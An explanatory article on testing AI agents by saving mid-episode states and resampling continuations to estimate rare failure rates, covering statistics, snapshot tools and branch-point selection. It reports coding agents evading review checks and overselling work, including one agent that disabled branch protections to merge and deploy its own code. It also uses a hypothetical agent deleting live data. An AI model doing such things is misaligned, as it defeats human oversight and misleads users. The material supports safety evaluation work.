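# Branching and resampling from intermediate states of agent trajectories

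## Why test an agent from the middle of an episode

In branching, a tester stops an AI agent partway through a task, saves the state at that point, and runs the agent onward from there many times. A language model picks its outputs partly at random, so the runs differ, and the tester can count how many end badly. Physicists and statisticians have used the same idea since about 1950 to study events too rare to turn up in ordinary simulation. Branching suits AI agents because their worst actions are often rare and come late in a long task. A test that always starts from the beginning uses most of its compute on steps where little happens.

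### The agent loop and its vocabulary

An agent of this kind is a language model inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

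Each new prompt begins with the full previous prompt, except when Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute in very long sessions. A tester can therefore save the text the model has seen at any step and submit it again. The state of the machine where the agent works is harder to preserve, because tool calls change its files and programs, and resubmitting the text does not undo those changes.

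A trajectory, or episode, is the full sequence of the agent's outputs and the environment's responses from the start of a task to its end. The state at a given step is everything that affects what happens next: the agent's context and memory, the files, running processes, outside services and any simulated user. A snapshot is a saved copy of a state from which execution can resume. The prefix is the part of the trajectory before a chosen point, and a continuation is a newly sampled run from that point to the end of the episode or to a fixed later point. A branch point is a state from which a tester runs more than one continuation. A prefix is off-policy if another model wrote it or an evaluator edited it. A full rollout is an episode that runs from the start without branching. To make a plain Monte Carlo estimate of the failure rate, a tester runs many independent full rollouts and divides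 the number of failures by the number of runs.

The failure is whatever harmful event the tester has defined, and the judge is the program, model or person that decides whether a trajectory contains it. A judge may have to check more than what the agent wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking. The outcome in that case depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

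### What base rates look like in real sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, estimates how often coding agents misbehave outside the laboratory. The study examined 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents, and some from Transluce's own use of such agents. A language model judged each transcript against detailed rubrics for two behaviours, monitor evasion and overselling. Monitor evasion means that the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. Overselling means that it gives the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for instance if unreviewed code went straight to production.

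| Severe cases, share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The difference between the columns shows that a coding agent's failure rate depends on the population of tasks and users, so a tester has to fix both for the rate to be meaningful. Sessions with no review process give the agent nothing to evade. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* attributes almost half of the severe evasion cases to a single user, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules for the agents to break. Without that user, the 1.9% rate would fall to about 1%. The rubric also told the judge to choose the lower severity when in doubt, so the figures may well be undercounts.

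In one of the severe cases, the agent did a lot of work before the harmful step. It built infrastructure changes on a separate branch of a repository and opened a request to merge them. The main branch required an approving review and a passing automated check. After the automated checks passed, the agent turned off both requirements, merged its own work, and turned them back on. The merge triggered a deployment. With full rollouts, a tester would need the agent to write the infrastructure code again in every trial. If the trials started from a snapshot taken just after the checks passed, each would last only a few steps. The snapshot would have to include the repository's protection settings, which never appear in full in the conversation.

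Sessions of this length are common. *SWE-chat* contains 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a study of activity on Anthropic's public API and in its coding agent Claude Code, found that only 0.8% of actions, or one in 125, appeared irreversible. The two populations differ, so the figures can't be combined exactly, but a typical coding session probably has few moments when the agent could make a serious and permanent mistake.

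### Failure probability as an average over states

Let P be the probability that an episode contains the failure. Fix a step, say the fortieth tool call, and let S be the state the agent is in at that step, which varies from episode to episode. For any particular state s, the conditional failure probability V(s) is the chance that a continuation from s ends in failure. Then

P = E[V(S)] = Σ Pr(S = s) × V(s),

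where the sum runs over all the states the agent could be in. In words: take every state the agent might have reached by the fortieth call, work out how likely failure is from there, and average the answers, counting each state in proportion to how often the agent reaches it. An episode that has already failed by then enters the average with V = 1, and one that has already ended safely with V = 0.

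The identity holds for any step, provided that the state includes everything that affects the outcome. If a tester leaves out, for example, a background process that is about to restart a server, two runs that look identical at step 40 can have different chances of failure, and V(s) has no single value.

The distribution of V across states depends on the step at which it is measured. At the start of a task there is only one state, and its V is P. At the end, V is 0 or 1 for every trajectory. If a failure requires a particular opportunity, then at some step in between, most states have a V close to zero and a few have a V far above P. Branching is useful to the extent that these high-V states exist and a tester can recognise them.

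Take an imaginary coding agent, to which later sections return. In 2% of episodes it reaches a state in which it holds production credentials, meaning keys that open a company's live systems. From there it deletes live data 1% of the time. Without the credentials it cannot delete live data at all. So

P = 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.0002,

or one episode in 5,000. A thousand full rollouts yield 0.2 expected failures, and there is an 82% chance that they yield none. A tester who sees none in a thousand can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is fifteen times the true figure.

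Running more episodes improves the estimate of a rare failure's probability P only slowly. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) gives the variance of the plain Monte Carlo estimate from N independent episodes, relative to P², as (1 − P)/(NP). If P is 0.0002, the standard error with 1,000 episodes is about 2.2 times P, and reducing it to a tenth of P takes roughly 500,000 episodes. The number of episodes needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to 1/P (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999, *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*), so a failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

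Suppose that an episode lasts 60 tool calls and that the agent picks up the credentials by call 40 if it does so at all. With full rollouts, the tester needs an average of 5,000 episodes, or 300,000 tool calls, to see the first deletion. With branching, the tester runs episodes only as far as call 40 until the agent has the credentials in one of them, which takes an average of 50 episodes, or 2,000 calls. The tester then runs continuations of 20 calls each from that state. It takes an average of 100 continuations, or another 2,000 calls, to see the first deletion. Branching therefore takes an average of 4,000 calls in total, compared with 300,000 for full rollouts.

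The factor of 75 somewhat overstates the benefit of branching. It assumes that every credentials state carries the same 1% risk and that the tester knows to look for credentials. A tester can't count on either in a real test, and so needs a risk score, a number for each state that guides the choice of where to branch and ideally rises with V(s). Branching is also not always worth the effort. A failure as common as severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat would appear about 19 times in a thousand full rollouts, which is enough to start with.

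### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

The calculation above concerns how soon a tester finds one failure. Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars have long treated this as a separate task from estimating how often failures happen. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define falsification as finding any disturbance in the environment that makes a system violate its specification. They define failure probability estimation as computing the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise. A third task, finding the most likely failure, lies between the two. They recommend falsification for discovering unknown failure modes and describe the failure probability as important for acceptance and certification. The distinction also applies to language model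 agents, although much of their randomness comes from the model's own sampling and not from the environment.

A tester searching for failures can use any method that finds them, such as starting from the most dangerous known state and returning repeatedly to states that looked promising. A single genuine failure justifies the effort, since a developer can read the transcript and look for the cause. But the number of failures found this way is misleading if reported as a failure rate, because the search favors states where failure seems likely.

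Suppose the tester in the credentials example runs 1,000 full rollouts and sees no deletions. Twenty of the rollouts reach a credentials state. The tester picks one of these states, runs 500 continuations from it and counts five deletions. The resulting rate of 1% estimates V(s) for that one state and is fifty times P. Pooling all the runs gives five deletions in 1,500, or 0.33%, which is still about seventeen times too high. The pooled figure also depends mostly on how the tester divides the runs between full rollouts and continuations. With 5,000 continuations and 50 deletions, it would be 0.83% for the same agent.

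The tester corrects for this by giving each sampled trajectory a weight, a number that scales its contribution so that the total represents the agent's ordinary behaviour. Here the tester multiplies the 1% by the 2% of episodes that reach such states, and recovers 0.0002. But from 500 continuations from one state, the tester learns a lot about that state and nothing directly about the other nineteen. The effective sample size, the number of independent and equally weighted samples that would give the same precision, can therefore be far below 500, and the tester has to account for this when calculating the error of a branched estimate.

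A search can also lead to an estimate that is too low. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, without exploring others. In the example, suppose agents without credentials also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying live data, perhaps through a deployment script with its own access. Because this risk applies to 98% of episodes, it would add 0.000098 to P, raising it by about half. A tester who started only from states where the agent has credentials would miss this risk and underestimate P, even after weighting those states correctly.

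*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a focus on estimation can accomplish all the tasks at once, because mapping where failures lie also turns up individual failures, including the most likely. This seems right, but an estimator also has to sample many low-risk states, because there are so many of them that their small risks may add up. That extra sampling is useful to someone who wants to tell others that an agent is safe enough to deploy, but not to someone who only wants a transcript to debug.

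### From particle physics to stored game states

The method dates back at least to a 1949 symposium on random simulation, whose proceedings were published as *Monte Carlo method* (Householder, Forsythe and Germond, eds., 1951). In that volume, Kahn and Harris considered how to estimate the transmission of particles through matter when very few get through. Whenever a particle passes from "a less important to a more important region" (quoted by Glasserman and colleagues), the simulation splits it in two, gives each copy half the original's weight, and follows the copies independently. Because the two weights add up to the original, the extra copies supply more information about the important region without inflating the estimate.

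This method, called splitting, copies trajectories that reach a risky state, continues each copy under unchanged rules, and divides the weight among the copies. Later researchers applied it, often at a series of thresholds, to problems such as buffer overflow in telecommunications networks. The main alternative, importance sampling, dates from the same decade. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, calls importance sampling "intrusive" because it changes the dynamics of the process to make the rare event more common, whereas splitting leaves the dynamics alone. Importance sampling draws samples from the altered behaviour (the proposal) and uses a likelihood ratio to correct each one to the behaviour whose failure rate the tester wants (the target). Splitting needs no such ratio, so a tester who can save an agent's state and run it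 again can use splitting without seeing the model's probabilities.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, adopted restarts for a different reason. A learner that always begins at the start of an episode may rarely reach the states it most needs to practise. The algorithm Go-Explore therefore stores states it has visited and returns to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) builds on Go-Explore. At intervals during training, its method runs simulations from each state in an archive to measure how well the current policy does from there. It then concentrates training on the states where the policy falls furthest short of the best known performance. On one map, where a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting a wall, a standard learner that always started from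 the beginning reached the goal with probability 0.5, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for the new method.

Gros and colleagues aimed to train a better driver, but their evaluation step amounts to estimating V(s) by running continuations, with success measured instead of failure. To return to an archived state, they use the environment's own restore function if it has one, and otherwise run a separate policy from the start until it reaches that state again. A racetrack simulator can restore a car from little more than its position and velocity, but a coding agent's state may include a half-finished database migration and a merge request on someone else's server.

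## Saving and restoring the state

Most tools for saving a coding agent's state save only part of it. When a snapshot leaves out part of the state, the tester measures the failure probability of a different state, and can't tell from the continuations alone whether that probability is higher or lower than the original state's.

### What a snapshot must hold

The table lists the main parts of the state. The examples are invented, and concern the coding agent that holds production credentials.

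| Part of the state | How a continuation changes if the snapshot omits it |
| --- | --- |
| Messages, including any summary that has replaced older ones | The summary had dropped the user's warning about production. The tester restores the full history instead, and the agent gets the warning back. |
| Memory files | The agent loses its own note that a cleanup script is unsafe, and runs the script. |
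| Files | The agent's messages describe a backup that no longer exists. |
| Processes and terminal session | A terminal variable had directed commands to the test database. Without it, the same command reaches production. |
| Databases | The agent repeats a migration on rows that it has already converted. |
| Simulated user | A user who had refused permission has no record of refusing, and now agrees. |
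| Clock | The credentials had an hour left in the original run but have expired in the continuation, so the deletion fails. |
| Credentials and permissions | An approval that the agent has already spent becomes valid again. |

Some of these omissions make the deletion more likely and others less likely, so a tester can't assume that an incomplete snapshot gives a cautious estimate.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can still finish its task after an incomplete restore. They took 50 tasks that an agent had completed in a clean run on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and crashed each run once at a random point. They then restored either the chat history alone or the chat history and the files, but never the running processes. When they replayed the recorded actions, 6% of the tasks succeeded with the chat history alone and 48% with the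 chat history and files. When a live model chose the actions, the figures were 28% and 34%.

The live model probably did better than the replay from chat alone because it could find out what was missing and rebuild it. With chat and files it did worse than the replay, and Wu and colleagues suggest that its attempts at repair pushed the run further off course. Even successful repairs are a problem for a safety tester, because an agent that reinstalls packages or looks for a lost login is doing things the original agent had no reason to do, and some of them may be risky.

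The state a snapshot must include depends on the task. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues restored the chat and files on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in code repositories, and every task succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, the same method succeeded on 28% of tasks with one agent and 42% with another, because those tasks often depend on background processes.

Saving files and process memory can still be too little if the terminal session is lost. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built StateFork, an interface for running the same agent on different snapshot systems so that developers can compare them. One of these is the group's own *Waypoint* (2026), which saves the files, the processes, their memory and the live terminal session, including its variables and background jobs. The group ran one search algorithm on Terminal-Bench with several systems. With Docker, which saves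 only files, the search did about as well as running the agent 20 times from the start and keeping the best attempt. It did worse with a version of Podman that also saved process memory. DAPLab attributes this to slower saves and the missing terminal session, which confused the agent. With Waypoint, the search matched the accuracy of the 20 runs in under ten minutes and later exceeded it, while the 20 runs took over two hours.

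The parts of a snapshot also have to come from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, the process's memory still holds the contents of files that no longer exist. Their system therefore saves files and memory together after the agent finishes an action, and on a restore it resumes the process only once the matching files are in place.

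### Services outside the machine

A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't cover a database or a payment service that runs elsewhere. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If a tester restores only the machine, the report disappears but the changes to the database remain. Planarian therefore places a proxy between the agent and the remote service. Before the agent changes a database row, the proxy stores the old values, and on a restore it writes them back. This works only for services that have a suitable undo operation and a proxy to record it, so it can't undo an email that someone has read.

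Repeated runs from one snapshot can also interfere with each other through such a service. Many services use a request's reference number to detect and ignore duplicates. A language model that resumes from before a payment tends to generate a new reference number, so this protection fails. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a simulated bank accepted the duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore, while 10 trials without one produced no duplicates. A tester who runs 100 continuations against one shared test bank may therefore make 100 payments. The balance will then be smaller for later continuations than for earlier ones, so their outcomes will no longer be independent samples from the same state.

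Credentials have a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues found that a single-use approval became usable again after a restore if the server checked only that the approval was genuine. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a runtime that, when it copies an agent, drops permissions that are expired, revoked, or limited to a certain number of uses. This is sensible for a deployed agent, but it can distort a test. If the original agent had an unused approval for one deletion, the copy lacks it and can't perform the deletion. It is usually better to give every branch its own private copy of the service, including the list of used approvals.

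A simulated user is easier to save, since it is normally another language model with its own instructions and message history. The tester has to save those separately from the agent's, because the user's instructions may include facts or goals that the agent hasn't been told.

### Resampling, replaying and copying

Testers can branch without restoring the whole state, and the cheaper methods restore very little of it.

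| Method | Cost | Fidelity | What it cannot restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resample one response | One model call per sample | Exact input, but the run stops after one output | Anything that tools would have done next |
| Replay recorded tool results | Almost nothing for the recorded steps | Exact as long as the agent makes the recorded calls | Results of new calls, and side effects of the recorded ones |
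| Copy the container or virtual machine | From milliseconds to minutes per copy, plus real tool use | High for whatever the copy includes | Remote services |
| Imitate the tools with a language model | Further model calls for the tools | Plausible, but not necessarily correct | The true result of a new call |

Dreadnode's tool AgentLens offers several of these methods. Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay* explains that in the cheapest mode, the tester sends the model exactly the same request again and collects new responses without running any tools. This is enough if the failure is a single decision, such as issuing a delete command, but it can't show whether the command would have worked or what the agent would have done after an error message. In a second mode, the tester edits the request before sending it, for example to change what a tool returned. The tester can't edit the model's earlier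 reasoning, because the model developer's servers reject reasoning whose cryptographic signature no longer matches. A third mode reruns a whole session with real tools.

Turn replay, which Dreadnode labels experimental, is the mode closest to branching as described here. AgentLens cuts the transcript at the chosen turn, restores the files from the nearest earlier snapshot in a version-control system, gives the agent the original results of its last tool calls, and lets it continue with real tools. Each continuation has its own copy of the files. AgentLens doesn't undo changes outside the working directory, so a server the agent started or a record it changed elsewhere may be in a different state than in the original run.

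*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) instead records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run. In its "cut-point replay", the developer picks some of these steps to run live, and the program returns the recorded output for the rest. In one incident, a trading agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. Chronicle sends the model's recorded faulty order to a new version of the trading tool to test whether the new version blocks it.

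If the run calls a replayed step more or fewer times than the original did, Chronicle stops with an error, but it doesn't detect when the same steps happen in a different order. A recording holds only a step's inputs and outputs, so it can be wrong if the result depended on a clock or a database. Replay also doesn't repeat a step's effects on the machine. If a recorded step wrote a file, replay returns the message that the file was saved but doesn't write it, so a live command that tries to read the file after the branch point will fail. A tester can therefore use recorded results to bring the conversation to the branch point, but needs some other way to bring the machine there.

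Chawla and Koul tested the method on six incidents of three steps each. In all six, it caught the faulty code and accepted the corrected code. A test that replayed every step could not distinguish between them because it never ran the tool. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents together with their fixes and checks, and used fixed outputs in place of a language model. The results support cut-point replay for testing a tool's safeguards, but provide little evidence about continuing a run with a model that may do something new.

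Another option is to rerun all the recorded commands from the beginning. In SWE-bench searches, Dong and colleagues found that returning to an earlier state this way took 14.2 seconds on average, about half of it spent repeating commands. The repeated commands can also give different results, for instance if an online package has changed. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real researchers' sessions, therefore accepts a replay only if the rebuilt files match the audited state. The check covers the files that the benchmark declares relevant to each task, so an overlooked file could still differ.

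Copying the running machine avoids most of these problems and has become fast. In the same measurements, E2B, a commercial sandbox that copies a whole virtual machine, took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it. DeltaBox took 11 and 2 milliseconds because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. Programs with a lot of data in memory gain even more. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reduced the time to copy a session of a chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to 1.03. Its copies share memory until one of them changes it, so six copies initially used 7.5 GB instead of 25.1 GB, and 12.2 GB instead of 27.9 GB after each had done some work.

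The slower systems are fast enough for most branched tests. The median turn in Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs lasted 3.3 seconds, so a continuation of 20 tool calls takes about a minute, and restoring a virtual machine, which takes half a second, adds less than 1%. Saving the state after every turn would add almost a third to the run time, at about a second per save. But the tester can skip many of these saves, because more than 75% of turns in Wu and colleagues' data changed nothing that a restore would need.

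Saving the complete state and isolating branches from each other deserve more attention than speed. DeltaBox runs many branches inside one virtual machine. The branches share the operating system's kernel and all files outside the task's repository, and DeltaBox doesn't save or restore either. That is reasonable for an agent that fixes bugs. But when studying whether an agent tampers with something outside its assigned directory, one branch could alter the starting conditions of the next.

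The evaluation framework Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a built-in way of saving progress, designed to let long evaluations recover from a crash. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* lists the saved items as the agent's messages and compacted history, selected directories (by default, the home directory), and Inspect's own event log and data store. Inspect does not save process memory, running tools, side effects outside the sandbox or any directory named .cache. It saves only between turns, by default every 500,000 tokens, and resumes from the latest save after a crash. It deletes the saves once an evaluation has finished, unless the tester changes the setting. Running many continuations from a chosen earlier step would take extra programming.

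Inspect does not resume an episode if the agent has created a setuid program (one that runs with its owner's privileges) in a saved directory. This restriction protects the tester's system, but creating a setuid program is also a well-known way to gain extra privileges. The episodes that Inspect can't resume may therefore include some that a safety tester most wants to branch from.

### Tools imitated by a language model

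Sometimes nobody can copy the environment. A company may have transcripts of past work but no snapshot of the servers involved, and it may not want to let an unreleased model act on live systems to find out whether it would cause damage. A language model can then simulate the tools by reading each tool call and writing a result the tool might have returned.

OpenAI tested how realistic this can be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 120,000 trajectories of the coding agent Codex from the company's own employees, sampled uniformly from the traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4. For the simulated runs, GPT-5.5 continued from a prefix of the original conversation, and GPT-5.4 imitated the tools with the help of four aids:

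- the rest of the original trajectory, so that the simulator could return the same result for an identical call and a similar one for a similar call, including failures such as a lost connection
- a container with the code as it stood at that time, where the simulator could actually run commands that needed no network or other outside state
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations
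- read-only access to network services, to check what a request would probably have returned

A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then received the shared prefix and the real and simulated versions of the final turn, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid seemed to help individually, and the gains added up.

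A score of 50% is parity because a discriminator that can't tell the two versions apart can only guess, and since their order is random, a guess is wrong half the time. A score near zero would mean that the simulations were easy to spot, and a score well above 50% would mean that they looked more real than the real runs.

The 49.5% is an average, so rare failures barely change it. If a fraction d of the simulations were obvious fakes and the rest were perfect, the discriminator would choose the simulated version in (1 − d)/2 of cases, which is 49.5% when d is 1%. OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with a simulator that fails completely in one trajectory in a hundred, and those could be the trajectories in which the agent does something unusual and dangerous. The first of the aids is also least useful in those trajectories, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge for any run in which the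 new model takes a very different path from the old one.

The score also depends on how good the discriminator is. The real runs came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so they differed in more than their tools, and the discriminator apparently made little use of that difference either. OpenAI tuned the simulator's and discriminator's prompts against each other over eight rounds, which makes the test harder to pass but may also have fitted the simulator to that particular discriminator. A simulated result can also look real without being correct. If the simulator reports that a deletion succeeded when the real server would have refused it, the transcript may be convincing, but the test will record a failure that could not have happened with the real server.

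### Checking that restored runs behave like the originals

Before running the model, a tester can check the restored environment by repeating the tool calls that the original agent made after the snapshot and comparing the results with the recording. Since no model is choosing the actions, any difference beyond harmless ones such as timestamps comes from the environment. The check won't reveal faults in parts of the state that those calls never touched.

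The next step is to resume the same model, with the same settings, from its own snapshots. Suppose the tester has 1,000 full rollouts of the coding agent, each with a snapshot at call 40, and runs one new continuation from each snapshot. If the restore is faithful, the original endings and the new ones are samples from the same distribution, so any behaviour should be about equally common in both. The tester has to choose the snapshots without regard to how the original runs ended. If the snapshots all came from runs that ended in failure, the new continuations would fail less often than the originals even with a perfect restore.

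With a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, neither set is likely to contain a single deletion, so the comparison has to rely on more common behaviour: how often the agent finishes the task, how many calls it makes, which tool it uses next and how often it gets an error. Even then, for something that happens in 2% of endings, a thousand runs in each set are enough to reliably detect only a change of about two percentage points or more, such as a rise to 4%.

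Williams and colleagues ran a check of this kind by having GPT-5.4 answer again from prefixes of its past conversations. In ChatGPT traffic, some misbehaviours were much rarer or more common in the new responses than in the originals, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates. The test used a different sampling pipeline from the live product. The team suspects this difference was the main cause of the mismatch and has since corrected it. In the internal coding traffic, where a language model imitated the tools, misbehaviour rates were similar in the new and real runs. This result is better evidence for the simulator than the discriminator's score because it concerns the agent's behaviour rather than the transcript's appearance, but it covers only misbehaviour common enough to count in both sets.

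## Choosing where to branch

Once a tester can restore states faithfully, they must choose which ones to restore. A thousand episodes of 60 tool calls each contain 60,000 possible branch points, and 100 continuations from every point would take six million runs. The tester needs a rule for picking a small number of branch points, and some idea of what the rule will miss.

### The ideal score

The best risk score is the conditional failure probability V(s) itself, which physicists call the committor. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, report how much it helps in adaptive multilevel splitting, an algorithm that repeatedly drops the trajectory with the lowest score and replaces it with a branch from one of the others. For a large number n of trajectories and a failure probability P, the variance of the estimate is

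- P(1 − P)/n for plain Monte Carlo
- −P² ln(P)/n for splitting with V(s) as the score
- at most 2P(1 − P)/n for splitting with any other score.

For the imaginary coding agent and n = 1,000, plain Monte Carlo has a standard error of 2.2 times P. The ideal score would reduce this to 0.09 times P, while a bad one would raise it to at most 3.2 times P. The expected value of the estimate is P whichever score is used, as long as every failing trajectory reaches the top score. Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest running the algorithm with two different scores and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap.

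Nobody knows V(s) in advance, since V at the start of the task is the number the tester wants to estimate. Any substitute has to account for the time left. Bréhier and Lelièvre simulated a noisy quantity that drifts back towards zero, and estimated how often it would be above a high level at the end of a trajectory. Scoring a trajectory by its current height ignores the chance that it crosses the level early and then sinks back, and in their hardest case 57% of the runs with this score returned an estimate of exactly zero. A score that also rose with elapsed time, once the trajectory was above the level, always gave a positive estimate. Likewise, a coding agent that obtains credentials at call 40 has 20 calls left to misuse them, but only one if it obtains them at call 59.

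### Too early and too late

The table follows one imaginary episode in which the coding agent deletes live data.

| Point in the episode | V(s) | Continuations needed per failure, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| Call 40: the agent holds production credentials | 0.01 | 100 |
| Call 52: it has written a cleanup script that names the live database | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Call 53: the script has run | 1 | 1 |

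A tester who branches at call 5, when V is still close to P, gets almost only safe endings and has to run 55 more calls each time. If the tester branches after call 53, every continuation contains the same deletion, so 100 continuations just repeat the same failure.

V(s) is the average of V over the possible next states. A step matters when V differs widely among those states. If every deletion goes through a script like this one, the agent writes such a script in 2.5% of continuations from the credentials state (0.025 × 0.4 = 0.01), and the other 97.5% end safely. The outcome depends mostly on whether the agent writes the script, and the last chance to resample that decision is just before it does.

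The best distance between the branch point and the failure depends on the tester's purpose. Branching from call 52 produces many failures, but they all involve the same script. This suits a developer who wants to know why the agent ran that script without checking. Failures are forty times rarer when branching from call 40, but they may involve different scripts or no script at all.

### Intervals and triggers

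The simplest rule is to branch at fixed intervals, which requires only a step count. *BranPO* (2026), a method for training agents, normally branches backwards from the last step. That takes too much computation in episodes of 32 steps or more, so for household tasks of up to 50 steps it divides each episode into four equal segments and branches by segment. *FOCUS* (2026), another training method, branches where the harness has just compacted the agent's history, because it is a convenient place to resume a run. These rules don't take into account what the agent is doing. They waste many continuations, but they don't require the tester to guess what a dangerous state looks like.

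A tester can turn such guesses into triggers by listing events, such as an irreversible tool call or newly gained access, and watching the log for them. The tester branches just after the agent gains access, but before the model writes an irreversible call. If the tester saves the state after the model writes the call but before it runs, every continuation begins by executing that call. The harness detects the call only once the model has written it, so the tester must already have a snapshot from the previous turn. Going back to that snapshot also means choosing a state because of what the agent did next, which is fine in a search for failures but biases an estimate of their rate.

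A trigger can fire often. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a fast classifier over 220,297 real tool calls, and it flagged 1.73% of them as dangerous. At that rate, a thousand 60-call episodes would produce about a thousand branch points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would leave 293 flagged calls, or about one in 750, but it would also drop two credential exposures that Olickel reviewed, which scored 0.59 and 0.58. Olickel wouldn't trust the classifier to secure a running agent, but a tester can accept its false alarms, which only waste some continuations.

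Harm that builds up over several ordinary steps is harder to catch. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each call looks routine, but together they leak confidential data. To catch this, a trigger would have to check the state as well as the action, for instance by firing whenever a confidential file is in a folder the agent can share.

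The search system in *Returning to Development States* (2026) helps coding agents finish hard tasks by ranking snapshots on simple signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, and starting new attempts from promising ones. Each new attempt gets the restored machine but an empty conversation. A safety tester could use the same ranking but would have to keep the conversation, because an agent with no record of how it got its credentials may treat them differently.

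### Models that read the transcript

A language model can read an unfinished transcript and score it directly. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a judge model checks coding runs against weighted criteria for the task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or recovered from an unproductive approach. Ideally the score equals the chance of success, but to pick the best of several runs at one task, the scores only need to rank the runs correctly, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate.

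The same allowance applies to a tester who ranks states by risk within one task, but not across tasks. If the judge gives every database task a higher score than every web design task, a tester using a combined ranking will run all the continuations from database tasks, regardless of what the agents are doing in them.

ProVer, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a judge only to choose where to branch. The judge compares successful and failed runs at the same task and proposes the segment that made the difference. ProVer then samples continuations from before and after that segment and uses the change in success rate to check the judge's proposal. Someone testing for rare failures may have no failed run to compare, so they can use this method only after finding the first failure.

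The check is worth running because a step can look decisive to a reader without affecting the outcome. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on a step should alter the history and run the agent on from there. Few researchers do this. Of the studies in the paper's reading list that diagnose agent failures, at most three restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it.

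### Learned predictors of failure

With enough recorded runs, a tester can estimate risk by counting, as *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does. An expert first chooses yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state, and ProbGuard counts how often each state leads to each of the others. For example, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, 31 of 184 recorded transitions (16.85%) led to the stove being on. From these transition rates, ProbGuard computes the chance of never reaching a state the expert has marked unsafe. One minus that chance is V(s), provided the chosen facts capture everything that matters.

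A model of this kind can estimate the risk of a failure that no recorded run contains by multiplying the rates of separate steps. For the coding agent, those would be 2% for obtaining credentials, 2.5% for writing the script and 40% for running it, which gives 0.0002. But a thousand episodes would contain only about 20 states where the agent has credentials, and probably none where it has written the script. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that none has zero probability. With a constant of 0.1 and three possible next states, the estimated chance of a script would be 0.1/20.3, or 0.5%. That figure comes entirely from the constant, so a tester couldn't report it as a rate, though it may be good enough to mark the state as worth branching from.

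Wang, Poskitt and colleagues designed ProbGuard to interrupt agents before they do harm. In driving scenarios, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds. Earlier warnings are usually better for a safeguard, but if a tester wants to branch close to the decision, the extra 23 seconds may only make each continuation longer and less likely to fail.

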